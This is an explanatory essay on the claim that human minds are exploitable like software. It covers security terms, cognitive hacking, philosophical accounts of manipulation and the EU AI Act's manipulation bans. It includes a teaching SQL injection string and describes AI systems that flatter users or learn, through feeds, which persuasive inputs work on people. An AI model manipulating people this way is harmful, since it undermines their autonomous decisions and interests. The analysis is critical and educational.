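# The human mind as an exploitable system: the software analogy, cognitive biases and beliefs tied to identity

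## Where the comparison with software comes from and what it claims

People who compare the human mind to exploitable software claim that it, like a computer program, has weaknesses that an outsider can find and use to make a person act against their own interests. Writers on computer security began making this comparison around 2000. Since then, a whistleblower from political consulting, critics of manipulative web design and people worried about artificial intelligence have also used it. Some of them now propose to catalogue human weaknesses much as engineers catalogue flaws in code.

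Psychologists were studying most of the supposed weaknesses under other names long before that. The weaknesses usually proposed are misplaced trust, cognitive biases (systematic departures of judgement or choice from a stated standard of good reasoning), and beliefs that people cannot give up without threatening their sense of self or their standing in a group. The software comparison adds an attacker and a claim about how much that attacker can do.

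### The security terms

Suppose a school's website has a box where a visitor types a pupil's name. A program behind the page pastes whatever arrives into a command for the database:

```
SELECT * FROM pupils WHERE name = 'Ada'
```

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. Now a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` into the box. The mark after the x closes the name early, and the rest of the typing becomes part of the command:

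```
SELECT * FROM pupils WHERE name = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

This command requests every pupil whose name is x or for whom 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the page prints the whole list. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this flaw as SQL injection, after the language in which the commands are written. The program fails to neutralise special characters, so the database treats what the visitor typed as a command "instead of ordinary user data".

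A vulnerability is a property of a system that lets someone make it act against its owner's interests. Here, the vulnerability is that the system pastes unchecked text into a command. The exploit is the particular string that the visitor typed, and anyone who understands the vulnerability can write others. The attack surface is every point where an outsider can feed input to the system, such as this box, the login page and the search bar. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes points where an attacker can extract data.

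A zero-day is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. NIST's *zero day attack* entry defines an attack that uses one as an attack that "exploits a previously unknown" vulnerability. A patch repairs the flaw. In the school's case, a programmer would change a line or two so that typed text always reaches the database as data. The same string would then only trigger a search for a pupil by that name, which would find no one. Zero-days are valuable because defenders can patch a flaw once they know about it, and the number of machines it still works on then usually starts to fall.

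*SQL Injections*, a University of Wisconsin course chapter, points out that SQL's designers worked almost a generation before the World Wide Web and could not have foreseen injection attacks. Such an attack needs a program that builds its commands while running, partly from text that users supply, and the Web made these programs common. A reasonable design therefore became dangerous when its surroundings changed. People later made much the same argument about the brain.

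### From false news to flawed thinking

On 25 August 2000 the press-release service Internet Wire received a forged email announcing that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of storage equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published it without checking, financial news services repeated it, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 before trading stopped. The forger, 23-year-old Mark Jakob, had sold the stock short, betting that its price would fall. The shares recovered almost all of the loss by the end of the day.

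The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) took the hoax as an early case of a third wave of attacks on networks. The first wave was physical, against wires and electronics. The second was syntactic, against the operating logic of computers, and the trick with the web form belongs there. He called the third semantic, because it targets "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content", and he summed up: "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." (The magazine printing of the essay, Communications of the ACM's *Semantic Network Attacks*, has a milder line, in which amateurs only "tend to" attack machines.)

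Schneier claimed less than people later read into the line. He observed that people tend to believe what they read and seldom check it, but he offered no theory of the brain. He even thought computers were worse off than people in one respect, because a program accepts a few rigid inputs and cannot request the corroboration that people instinctively look for. He noted that the investors who lost most in the Emulex affair had preprogrammed sell orders. Schneier credited the three-part scheme to the defence writer Martin Libicki. In *The Mesh and the Net*, Libicki (1994) was describing misinformation slipped into exchanges among intelligent software agents rather than attacks on people.

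The phrase "cognitive hacking" followed in 2002, when George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson of Dartmouth College published *Cognitive hacking*, a magazine article that opens with the same hoax. In the much longer *Cognitive Hacking* (2003), they separated autonomous attacks, which run entirely inside computers, from cognitive attacks, which work only if a human user changes behaviour. They counted fraud and propaganda on the Web as cognitive attacks even when nobody breaks into anything, and conceded that the line between this category and ordinary advertising is hard to draw.

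The same three researchers also tried to work out which input an attacker would do best to falsify. In a short workshop paper, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, in *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, imagine a gambler who bets on a long series of races between two horses. Horse 1 wins with probability $p$ and pays $o_1$ dollars for each dollar bet on it; horse 2 wins with probability $1-p$ and pays $o_2$. To make wealth grow as fast as possible over many races, the gambler should split the money in proportion to each horse's chance of winning. Wealth then grows at the rate

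$$W = p \log(p\,o_1) + (1-p)\log((1-p)\,o_2)$$

The attacker wants $W$ to look larger than it is, so that the victim decides to play. A small lie about the odds raises the apparent $W$ at a rate of $p/o_1$ for the first horse and $(1-p)/o_2$ for the second. In an even race where each horse pays 2, $W$ is zero and there is no point in playing. If the attacker persuades the victim that horse 2 pays 3, the formula gives growth of about 22 percent a race. Once the victim is playing, the attacker starts to influence which bets the victim places.

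The gambler in this model reasons perfectly but from false numbers, whereas most people now associate hacking a mind with faults in the reasoning itself.

Some security researchers first treated biases in reasoning as a design problem. *Leveraging Behavioral Science to Mitigate Cyber Security Risk* (Pfleeger and Caputo, 2012) opens with Schneier's line about professionals. After interviewing practitioners, Pfleeger and Caputo focused on two features of users, bias and cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands). They aimed to help engineers build security that accounts for both.

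Christopher Wylie, a former research director at Cambridge Analytica, viewed cognitive biases as an attacker would. The firm used Facebook data to profile voters, and Wylie later turned whistleblower and testified to the US Congress in 2018. In his memoir, _Mindf*ck_ (2019), he traces his outlook to a summer among hackers in Montréal, where he learned that "every system has weaknesses waiting to be exploited". Elsewhere in the book he applies this to people, writing that in psychological warfare "the weak points are flaws in how people think" and that someone who wants to hack a mind must "identify cognitive biases and then exploit them". These passages show what Wylie believed the firm was doing, but they don't establish whether its targeted advertising moved many votes.

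Harry Brignull, a designer who coined several of the current terms for manipulative interfaces, quotes that passage in Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* and applies it to commerce. One company he mentions, Convertize, offers its readers a library of biases as ideas for A/B tests, in which a business shows different versions of a page to different visitors and keeps whichever performs better. Announcing a new book, Schneier (2022) extended the vocabulary to any system of rules. His example was the tax code, where the vulnerabilities are loopholes and the exploits are avoidance strategies.

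### The brain as bad code

The boldest versions of the comparison come from people who worry about AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Persuasion Tools* starts from the writer Wei Dai's prediction that future systems will supply the most convincing arguments for any conclusion to any audience. The essay, which is labeled as speculation, asks whether taking arguments at face value might already be "a security vulnerability" for most people.

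trevor (2023), a pseudonymous author on the rationality forum LessWrong, was much less tentative. In *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, posted that November, trevor argued that any naturally evolved mind, even an alien one, would probably resemble the human brain, described there as "a kludge of spaghetti code" running in surroundings it did not evolve for. A kludge is a clumsy fix that happens to work, and spaghetti code is programmers' slang for a program too tangled to follow. trevor claimed that such a mind would have zero-days, and that humanity had barely begun to find its own zero-days before companies became able to record the behaviour of millions of people for hours a day.

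The post argues that a multi-armed bandit algorithm can find flaws in the human mind even though nobody can read the mind's code. The algorithm tries many options and shifts towards whichever gets the best results. Run on a social media feed, it "will keep trying until it finds something that works", and nobody needs to know why it works. The main example is what trevor calls a clown attack, which makes ridiculous or low-status people the most visible advocates of an idea so that others avoid thinking about it. The post claims that this generally works on everyone who is not already aware of it, and that the power of such influence systems has been growing tenfold every four years. It gives no measurements for either claim. It advises readers to shrink the attack surface by covering webcams, keeping phones out of sensitive conversations and spending less time on social media.

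In 2026 the security writer K. Melton, under the name cptkj, tried to map the mind's whole attack surface in *Intro to Reality Pentesting*. The title comes from penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to attack its systems and report the flaws. Her map has five layers. The outermost, the Sensory Interface, covers the senses and also what a person gives off, such as voice, face and habits, which an attacker can collect and use to tailor the next input. (These outputs are the human counterpart of the data-extraction points in the NIST definition.) The next layer is the NeuroCompiler, her name for the fast, automatic interpretation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. She thinks most exploits land there, and she describes a cognitive bias as "a targeting manual" for an attacker. Beneath it, the Mind Kernel holds beliefs, memories and identity. She named it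 after the core of an operating system because changing this layer changes how a person forms beliefs from then on.

The remaining two layers lie between people. The Mesh is what emerges in a group whose members share purposes or stories, and the Cultural Substrate is the set of assumptions a whole civilisation takes for granted. To show how someone might attack a Mesh, Melton offers a thought experiment in which an adversary wants to change an organisation's culture over 18 months. The adversary picks the five best-connected employees and shapes only what those five read and hear, and the rest of the staff pick up the change from them.

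Melton describes some five billion connected minds as running "unpatched cognitive firmware" (firmware is the software built into a device), with no equivalent of the CVE list, the public register of known software flaws. She cites a start on one, the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, which has more than 350 entries covering people, organisations and AI systems. She acknowledges that her metaphor has limits, since nobody can update a person's habits and social circle overnight, and a mind keeps no log that would distinguish a planted belief from one that developed on its own. She calls the framework a first proposal and asks readers to look for its flaws.

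Schneier (2026) recommended her essay in an April blog post, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, calling the scheme compelling and saying he had never heard cognition described this way before. He had written about a related idea, semantic attacks, in 2000, but the layers in her scheme are new. Academics have not settled the vocabulary either. *Characterising Cyber Cognitive Attacks*, an article in the RUSI Journal, reviews 100 references and offers another definition.

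The most recent version of the comparison grew out of AI's success at finding software flaws. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and it set up Project Glasswing with dozens of American organisations to repair such flaws before attackers could reach them. Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI in Brussels, and Sam Klein, co-founder of the organisation Public AI, extended the idea in the Belgian newspaper De Standaard to "another complex system full of vulnerabilities: the human brain". They describe today's clickbait, scams and mass A/B testing as brute force, comparable to guessing a password by trying endless combinations. They expect that AI will next be able to predict which message will work on whom, when and why.

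An attack, as Ginis and Klein use the term, does not always need an attacker. A chatbot tuned to be agreeable may tell people whatever they want to hear, and a recommendation system may end up promoting fear and anger because they hold attention. Ginis and Klein also include deliberate fraud, such as the 2024 video call in Hong Kong that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, in which every participant except the deceived employee was an AI-generated fake. They propose a Glasswing for cognition, with a shared registry of manipulation techniques and tests of how persuasive and flattering an AI model is before its release. They think the analogy is limited because the mind, unlike software, has no intended function, and human attention has no owner who will pay to defend it.

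### The argument in five steps

None of these writers lays the case out premise by premise, and few of them hold all of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The mind responds to inputs in lawful ways.
2. Some inputs make it act against the person's interests.
3. An outsider can find those inputs.
4. They work reliably and on many people.
5. They give control over outcomes that matter.

Therefore minds should be mapped and defended as attackable systems.

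"Lawful" in the first premise means only that a change of input shifts responses in a regular way, as a change of wording might shift the share of a crowd that says yes. It does not require that anyone can predict what one person will do on one occasion. The second premise depends on some account of a person's interests, but it does not require that the person be biased. Investors who sold Emulex because of the forged release may have reasoned quite well from the information they had.

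Wylie and trevor would defend the third premise differently. Wylie's attacker starts from a known bias and designs a message around it, so what the attacker can do depends on how good the psychology is. The attacker in trevor's post needs no psychology, only a great many trials and a way to measure the results. Failing to find good exploits by starting from known biases would not show that running many trials must fail too.

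Either of the last two premises could be true without the other. An input might work on nearly everyone without changing anything they care about, or it might ruin one victim and have no effect on the next thousand. The alarm in trevor's and Melton's writing comes from supposing that a single weakness can have both wide reach and serious consequences. A person could also accept only half of the conclusion, since a registry of manipulation techniques might be worth having even if most of its entries turned out to be minor.

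### Six questions about severity

Security engineers score vulnerabilities to help decide which to repair first. Melton looks for an equivalent score for a person's susceptibility to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and finds that the field has none. Six questions can serve as a partial substitute. The school's web form shows what the answers look like for a serious weakness.

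- How often does the exploit work? On the form, every time.
- Can the attacker choose the outcome? To a large extent. One string prints the list, and depending on how the programmer set up the database, another might alter or delete it. An attacker who can cause confusion but cannot steer it has much less.
- How many people does it work on? In the software case this means how many sites, and the answer is every site that runs the same faulty program.
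- Does the target notice? Probably not, unless someone at the school reads the logs.
- How long does the effect last? A stolen list stays stolen. A deleted one may come back from a backup.
- How hard is the weakness to repair? Here the form does well, since the fix takes a line or two and every copy of the program can receive it.

The answers can't be combined into a single number, because how much each one matters depends on the attacker's situation. A trick that works once in a thousand attempts is profitable for someone who can send a million messages for almost nothing, but useless to someone with one chance at one particular person. Even a single incident can give a mixed result. Jakob got the outcome he wanted from many strangers within about an hour. The false belief was gone by evening, but the investors who had sold at $43 did not get their shares back.

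## What would count as exploiting a mind

Mark Jakob's forged press release and the string in the school's web form both got a system to do something its owners did not want. Security researchers have a stricter account of what makes the string an exploit, based on the states a program can get into, and it is hard to find a good equivalent in a mind.

### Weird machines

Some programs copy input into a fixed stretch of memory without checking whether it fits. Input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the address of the instruction the program will go to next. Early attackers put their own instructions in the overflow and pointed the program at them. They later found that they could instead string together fragments of code already in the target. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, describe the result as a "weird machine" inside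 the target. The borrowed fragments are its instruction set, and the attacker's input is the program that runs on it. They regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the system can perform a computation its owners thought impossible.

In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), the security researcher Thomas Dullien precisely defined what it means to exploit a program. The developer intends to build a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them when an input arrives. The actual code only imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer. Most of the time, the computer's memory either corresponds to an intended state or is briefly in transition between two of them. Dullien calls any other configuration a weird state. In a weird state, the program keeps applying its usual rules to data they weren't written for, and whoever chooses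 the inputs can steer what happens. In his definition, an attacker exploits a program by getting it into a weird state and then sending inputs that make it violate a security property of the intended machine.

His example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password gets the secret back, and the server deletes the pair. The security property is that nobody can do better than guessing. There are $2^{32}$ possible numbers, about four billion, so an attacker who exchanges $n$ messages with the server should have

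$$P(\text{attacker obtains the secret}) \le \frac{n}{2^{32}}$$

Dullien then writes the server in two ways and gives the attacker the unusual power to flip a single bit of memory, once, at any moment.

One version stores the pairs as a chain, with a third number in each pair giving the location of the next. The attacker stores a few pairs next to the victim's and flips a bit in one of these location numbers, so that the server starts reading one cell too far along and reads one of the attacker's secrets as a password. The attacker sends that number, and the server replies and frees the three cells it treats as the finished record. The last of these holds the victim's password, which the server overwrites with a number the attacker can predict (12 in Dullien's walk-through). The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret, although the server has only followed its ordinary routine since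 the one bit was flipped.

The other version keeps the pairs in a plain row of cells and searches it from the start each time. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this version helps the attacker no more than sending about 10,000 extra messages would, which is very few compared with the four billion possibilities. Only one of the two versions is exploitable, even though both have the same specification and face the same attacker.

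### Hypnosis as a test case

A mind would have a weird machine only if an outsider could put someone into an abnormal state and then steer them, input by input, to a result they would never have accepted. Most of what people call mind hacking doesn't involve an abnormal state. The Arup employee who fell for the fake video call was doing what employees normally do when senior colleagues give an instruction. Similarly, when a thief logs into a bank with a stolen password, the bank's computer never leaves its intended states. A seizure set off by flashing lights is an abnormal state, but nobody can steer a person through it, so it is more like a crash.

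The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) says the power of hypnosis and subliminal advertising to bypass deliberation is "almost certainly wildly exaggerated". Hypnosis as films portray it would meet every condition for exploiting a mind. The hypnotist's opening routine would put the subject into a trance, and the suggestions that follow would be the program.

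A 1965 experiment suggests why people might overrate hypnosis. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans asked hypnotised volunteers to do things that looked dangerous, such as throwing acid at an assistant. Most of them tried, and so did volunteers who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants later said they had assumed that nobody running a university experiment would let anyone get hurt. Trust in the experimenters would explain the behaviour of both groups without any special state, so the result removes the best-known reason for thinking that a hypnotist can program someone against their will. Hypnosis may still have effects, since some people report real changes under suggestion, including less pain.

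### Does the mind have to be a program?

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that the mind is literally a kind of program. In this view, called the computational theory of mind, thinking consists of transforming representations according to rules, and the brain is the hardware that does it. Others reject the theory. The argument for treating minds as attackable doesn't depend on who is right, because its first premise requires only that responses to inputs follow regular patterns. For example, many migratory birds navigate by sensing magnetic fields, and the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, the catalogue of human weaknesses that K. Melton cites, notes that radio interference could exploit this sense. We can see how that attack might work without believing that a bird runs software. Being a program also doesn't make something exploitable, as Dullien's second server shows.

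How regular the responses have to be depends on the attack. A mass mailing can work by shifting the average response slightly, but programming a particular person through a series of states requires much more regular responses, because errors build up. If an attack needs ten steps and each works independently with probability 0.9, the whole sequence succeeds $0.9^{10}$ of the time, or about 35 percent. If each step works 60 percent of the time, which would be an impressive effect in most of psychology, the sequence succeeds about 6 times in a thousand. A skilled con artist will do better, because they can see a step fail and try something else. But they are improvising with a person who may be getting suspicious, which is quite different from running a finished exploit.

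Dullien gives some support to the view that the brain has many exploitable flaws. He argues that complexity helps attackers, and that an attacker with enough time to prepare can exploit most programs. By that argument, a brain made of what trevor calls "spaghetti code" would presumably be exploitable too. But software attackers can practise on their own copy of the target, resetting it after every failure until the exploit works. Someone attacking a mind has no copy of the person to practise on, and the person remembers failed attempts. The attacker can experiment on many similar people instead, but this mostly shows how people respond on average.

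### The missing specification

The most serious objection to the comparison comes from the security literature. Dullien writes that when a security problem comes from faulty software, it is "impossible to even define 'flaw'" without considering what the bug-free version would have been. Bratus and Shubina, in *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, see only one technical difference between writing exploits and normal programming, which is that the target's engineers did not anticipate the computation. A mind had no engineers and, as Ginis and Klein conceded, has no intended function. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to call a human tendency a bug.

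Part of the objection can be answered. Dullien separates malfunctions from security violations, and to recognise a violation he needs only a few statements about what must never happen, like the one for the tiny server. People could write such statements about themselves without a full theory of how their minds ought to work. "Nobody gets my savings by lying to me" would be a reasonable start. But they would still need a standard for deciding what belongs on the list, and writers on this subject have used three.

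One possible standard is evolved function, meaning what a capacity did for our ancestors that caused it to spread. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy leans towards this standard when it describes hacking as repurposing functions that evolved for something else. Its own example is skateboarding, which uses an ability to balance on two feet that evolved for walking. Skateboarding therefore counts as a hack, even though nobody is attacking the skateboarder. The standard also misses real attacks, such as a salesman giving a small gift to get a large order. If people evolved to return favours, the gift makes that capacity do exactly what it evolved to do.

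Norms of rationality, such as consistency and the rules of probability, are a sharper standard. Psychologists can test whether someone meets them, and a person whose preferences run in a circle could in theory fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with the same goods and less money. But someone can follow these norms and still be exploited. The gambler in the model by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson breaks no rule but gets fleeced because the bets are based on false odds. Some violations of the norms are also harmless. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die. Choosing differently is inconsistent, since both figures describe the same operation, but a patient swayed by the survival figure isn't harmed if the operation is the right choice.

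The remaining candidate is the person's own considered interests, or what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This standard gives the right result for the skateboarder, the gambler and the patient, but it fails when the influence changes the interests themselves. A lonely student might join a religious sect, hand over an inheritance and drop every old friend. Ten years later, the member knows exactly how the sect recruits people, has thought hard about it and is grateful. Judged by the member's present interests, nothing went wrong, because the attack changed the specification. Using the student's interests from before the first meeting would fix this case, but it would also count some good education as an attack. A different student might go to university expecting to take over the family firm and, after four years of good teaching, no longer want to run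 it.

Considered interests are still the best of the three, and they fit the definition of a vulnerability, which refers to the owner's interests. For most fraud, the choice between earlier and later interests doesn't matter, because the victims would have objected beforehand and they object afterwards. The choice matters only for slow influences that change what a person cares about, including some that people fear most.

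### Persuasion, lies, threats and offers

Suppose a roofer wants a recently widowed woman to pay for a new roof. He could show her photographs of the rotten beams and explain what will happen to them in a wet winter. This is rational persuasion, because he gives her reasons she can check, and the photographs would show no rot if there were none.

He could also show her photographs of somebody else's beams. This is deception, and her reasoning may be perfect, as the gambler's was. It still counts as an exploit in the security sense, because it uses her trust in a tradesman's evidence to make her act against her interests.

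If the roofer threatens to smash her windows unless she signs, he is coercing her. She too acts against the interests she had that morning, but the threat works by changing her options and doesn't depend on any weakness in how she thinks. Signing might be sensible once the threat is real, and her mind would be no better designed if she had no fear of broken windows.

A discount for booking before October also changes her options, by adding one. She can turn it down and be no worse off than before he rang the bell. If the discount is real and the roof needs replacing, the offer is fair, however much he wants her to accept it.

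Now suppose the roof has ten good years left, and he tells her so. Then he mentions how proud her husband was of the house and wonders aloud what her husband would think of it now. He has not lied to her, threatened her or offered her anything. Most people would say he is manipulating her, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough families. One family defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without deliberating would be a perfect example, if such messages worked. Read strictly, though, this definition excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. The target of a guilt trip, for instance, is usually deliberating quite hard. Read loosely, the definition counts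 any influence that isn't rational as bypassing reason, and then it includes too much. Few people would call it manipulative to wear a suit to a job interview, even though the candidate is trying to make an impression and the suit is poor evidence of what they will be like day to day.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a narrower version, in which "manipulation is hidden influence". The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it, and the manipulator typically uses known weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account is the closest to the security vocabulary, since an influence that its target cannot see resembles a zero-day. The standard counterexample is a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows exactly what is going on. A defender can reply that nagging isn't manipulation, since either the parent could have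 held out and gave in for a bad reason, or the parent could not hold out and the nagging amounts to coercion. This reply rescues the definition but implies that an open guilt trip isn't manipulative, which few people will accept.

Another family of definitions treats manipulation as trickery. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago fits this definition well, because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. So does the roofer, who gets the husband to think more about his pride than about the condition of the roof. Peer pressure does not fit, because teenagers who tell a friend they will think less of him if he refuses a cigarette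 may be telling the truth.

That case suits the remaining family, in which manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Iago is a counterexample to this view, because he imposes no penalty on Othello for ignoring him. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most writers in this family claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

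Two books from 2025 try to get past the stalemate. Noggle now argues that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which is a faulty belief or emotion in the case of trickery and a choice against the person's own better judgement in the case of pressure. Pressure may not always work that way, since a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have judged well. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation cannot be defined. He describes it as a cluster of features that cases share to different degrees, including concealment and the use of psychological vulnerabilities. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism holds the cluster together. If Cohen is right, the comparison between minds and machines was part of the idea of manipulation before any computer scientist took it up. He also thinks that much manipulation is harmless, as when a host quietly puts an insecure guest at ease.

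Michael Klenk's account of manipulation is useful for cases without a human attacker. On his account, a manipulator need not intend to trick anyone. Someone manipulates people by influencing them without caring whether the method reveals any reason for them to do what the manipulator wants. A company whose recommendation system promotes whatever holds attention would seem to be manipulating its users, even if nobody there wishes them harm.

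### Four ordinary cases

Some everyday acts count as exploitation under one definition but not another. For example, a health agency runs a truthful advert that shows a smoker's ruined lungs. An employer enrols all new staff in a pension unless they fill in a form to opt out. A doctor gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a painkiller. A woman sincerely praises a colleague's work shortly before asking him for a favour.

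| Case | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening advert | On the loose reading | Only if the fear exceeds the danger | No | No |
| Default pension | Yes, for staff who never think about it | No | Hardly, since leaving takes one form | Often, since few staff know why it is the default |
| Placebo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sincere flattery | On the loose reading | No | A little, if he feels he owes her something | Only if she hides what she is after |

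Of these cases, the placebo comes closest to meeting every criterion for exploitation, even though the patient may feel better afterward. If the doctor admits that the pill has no active ingredient and it still helps, the doctor is no longer tricking the patient or hiding anything, but the relief still doesn't come from the patient's own reasoning.

Defenders of defaults like the pension often argue that the employer has to choose some default, so choosing a helpful one can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door. However, the man is at fault because he harmed his rival, whereas the pension leaves most staff better off, although an employee with expensive debts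 might do better to take the cash.

None of the four is clearly an exploit if an exploit has to work against the person's considered interests. But the advert relies on fear, the pension on inertia, the placebo on trust in doctors, and the flattery on a man's enjoyment of praise, and a fraudster could put any of these to worse use.

### The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy defines "cognitive vulnerabilities" as "potentialities for misuse" and calls the phrase misleading because it implies weakness. It compares them to file encryption in an operating system, which protects the owner's files but lets a criminal who gains control of it lock the owner out and demand a ransom. The main human example is the norm of reciprocity. The taxonomy describes this norm as indispensable to society but lists it as a vulnerability because someone can give a gift in order to get something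 back. It also lists a technique that uses the norm, door-in-the-face, in which a person makes a large request that they expect the target to refuse, then a smaller one that looks like a concession.

This definition avoids the specification objection, since a capacity doesn't have to be faulty for someone to misuse it. But it also makes almost everything a vulnerability. The taxonomy includes the ability to hear high-pitched sounds, because a device called the Mosquito drives teenagers away with a whine that older adults cannot hear. It defines a threat actor as anyone who isn't completely transparent about their intentions, which would include someone planning a surprise party. According to the taxonomy, a cognitive system will also usually stop working without its vulnerabilities. If so, trying to remove them is often a mistake, and we can only defend against particular uses of them.

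A draft of version 2.0 of the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy tightens this somewhat. It defines the cognitive attack surface as all the routes by which someone can manipulate a system's information processing "without informed consent", which excludes the skateboarder. The draft also distinguishes social engineering, such as convincing someone that a false story is true, from cognitive hacking, which exploits limits on attention, processing or trust. Social engineering is the payload, and cognitive hacking is the delivery mechanism. The draft sorts attacks into four layers: the physical brain, individual thinking, social ties and formal rules.

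The taxonomy gives each entry a maturity level, from "theoretical" to "well-established", based on how much evidence there is that the technique exists and works. The levels don't measure damage, so a well-established technique could still do little harm. The taxonomy shows how many kinds of influence a person could misuse, but how many of them are dangerous would have to be measured separately.

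### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act had to draw the line in a form that courts could enforce. Two of the practices prohibited by Article 5 concern manipulation. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. The decision must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

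The other ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which is a much narrower sense of "vulnerability" than the taxonomy's. The system must again materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A prosperous, healthy adult with a strong confirmation bias has no vulnerability in this sense, though the ban on manipulative techniques would still protect them.

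Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission published guidance on 4 February, and Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidance does not bind courts but will probably influence them. Penalties became available that August. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance's examples include hiding an image that viewers don't consciously perceive, which is a subliminal technique, and playing background audio that makes users anxious enough to change what they do, which is a manipulative one.

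The guidance also describes what the bans do not cover. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that "lawful persuasion" operates transparently and respects individual autonomy. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* takes the underlying goal of both bans to be protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. That is close to the concern of philosophers who say that manipulation bypasses reason, but the harm condition makes the law much narrower than their definitions. An AI system that tricked people into exercising more would probably be manipulative on several of the philosophical accounts, but it would be hard to prosecute.

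The bans can apply to a company that never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough, although Freshfields notes that the guidance may exclude some incidental manipulation. This gives a regulator some means of acting against the attacks without an attacker that worried Ginis and Klein. The regulator would still have to show that users would otherwise have decided differently, and that significant harm resulted or was likely.

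The EU has since added another ban to the list through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that it covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the two bans on manipulation, this ban does not require proof of what a person would otherwise have decided.

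## Perception: illusions, flashing images and altered pictures

The cases that look most like software exploits come from perception. An optical illusion works on most people and keeps working after someone explains it. Certain flashing images can trigger seizures in susceptible people within seconds. Neither effect depends on what the person trusts, wants or believes.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

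The two rows of dashes below are the same length:

```
<---------------->
>----------------<
```

Most people see the lower line as longer, especially in a proper drawing with long fins. The German psychiatrist Franz Müller-Lyer published the figure in 1889. Someone who has just measured both lines will correctly say they are the same length, but the lower one will still look longer.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory partly on this fact. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that specialised systems carry out perception using their own limited store of information, and that they have no access to the rest of what a person knows. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a narrower claim, that early vision is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that what a person believes or wants does not alter how it works in a way that makes sense given the content of the belief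 or desire. Beliefs can still affect where people look and what they conclude from what they see.

Critics have offered many apparent counterexamples. In one well-known experiment, hills looked steeper to people wearing a heavy backpack. Frank Durgin and colleagues later told some participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, and the effect disappeared. Apparently the earlier volunteers had guessed what the backpack was for and answered accordingly. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that most of the other counterexamples have similar faults. Their opponents point out that the brain has many connections running back from higher areas to the visual cortex, which would be odd if those connections had no effect on vision.

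Experience may change how strongly people see an illusion. People who judge the Müller-Lyer figure repeatedly see a weaker illusion. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits found that American students needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in southern Africa saw almost no illusion. Some researchers concluded that growing up among buildings with straight edges and square corners produces the effect. Dorsa Amir and Firestone disputed this in 2025, partly because some animals see the illusion, as do children who have just gained sight after being blind from birth. Nobody in this dispute thinks that telling people about the illusion makes it go away.

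The illusion is reliable and hard to repair, but it isn't much use to an attacker. The figure can only make one line look somewhat longer, and a viewer who knows about the illusion can ignore it when deciding how much wood to cut.

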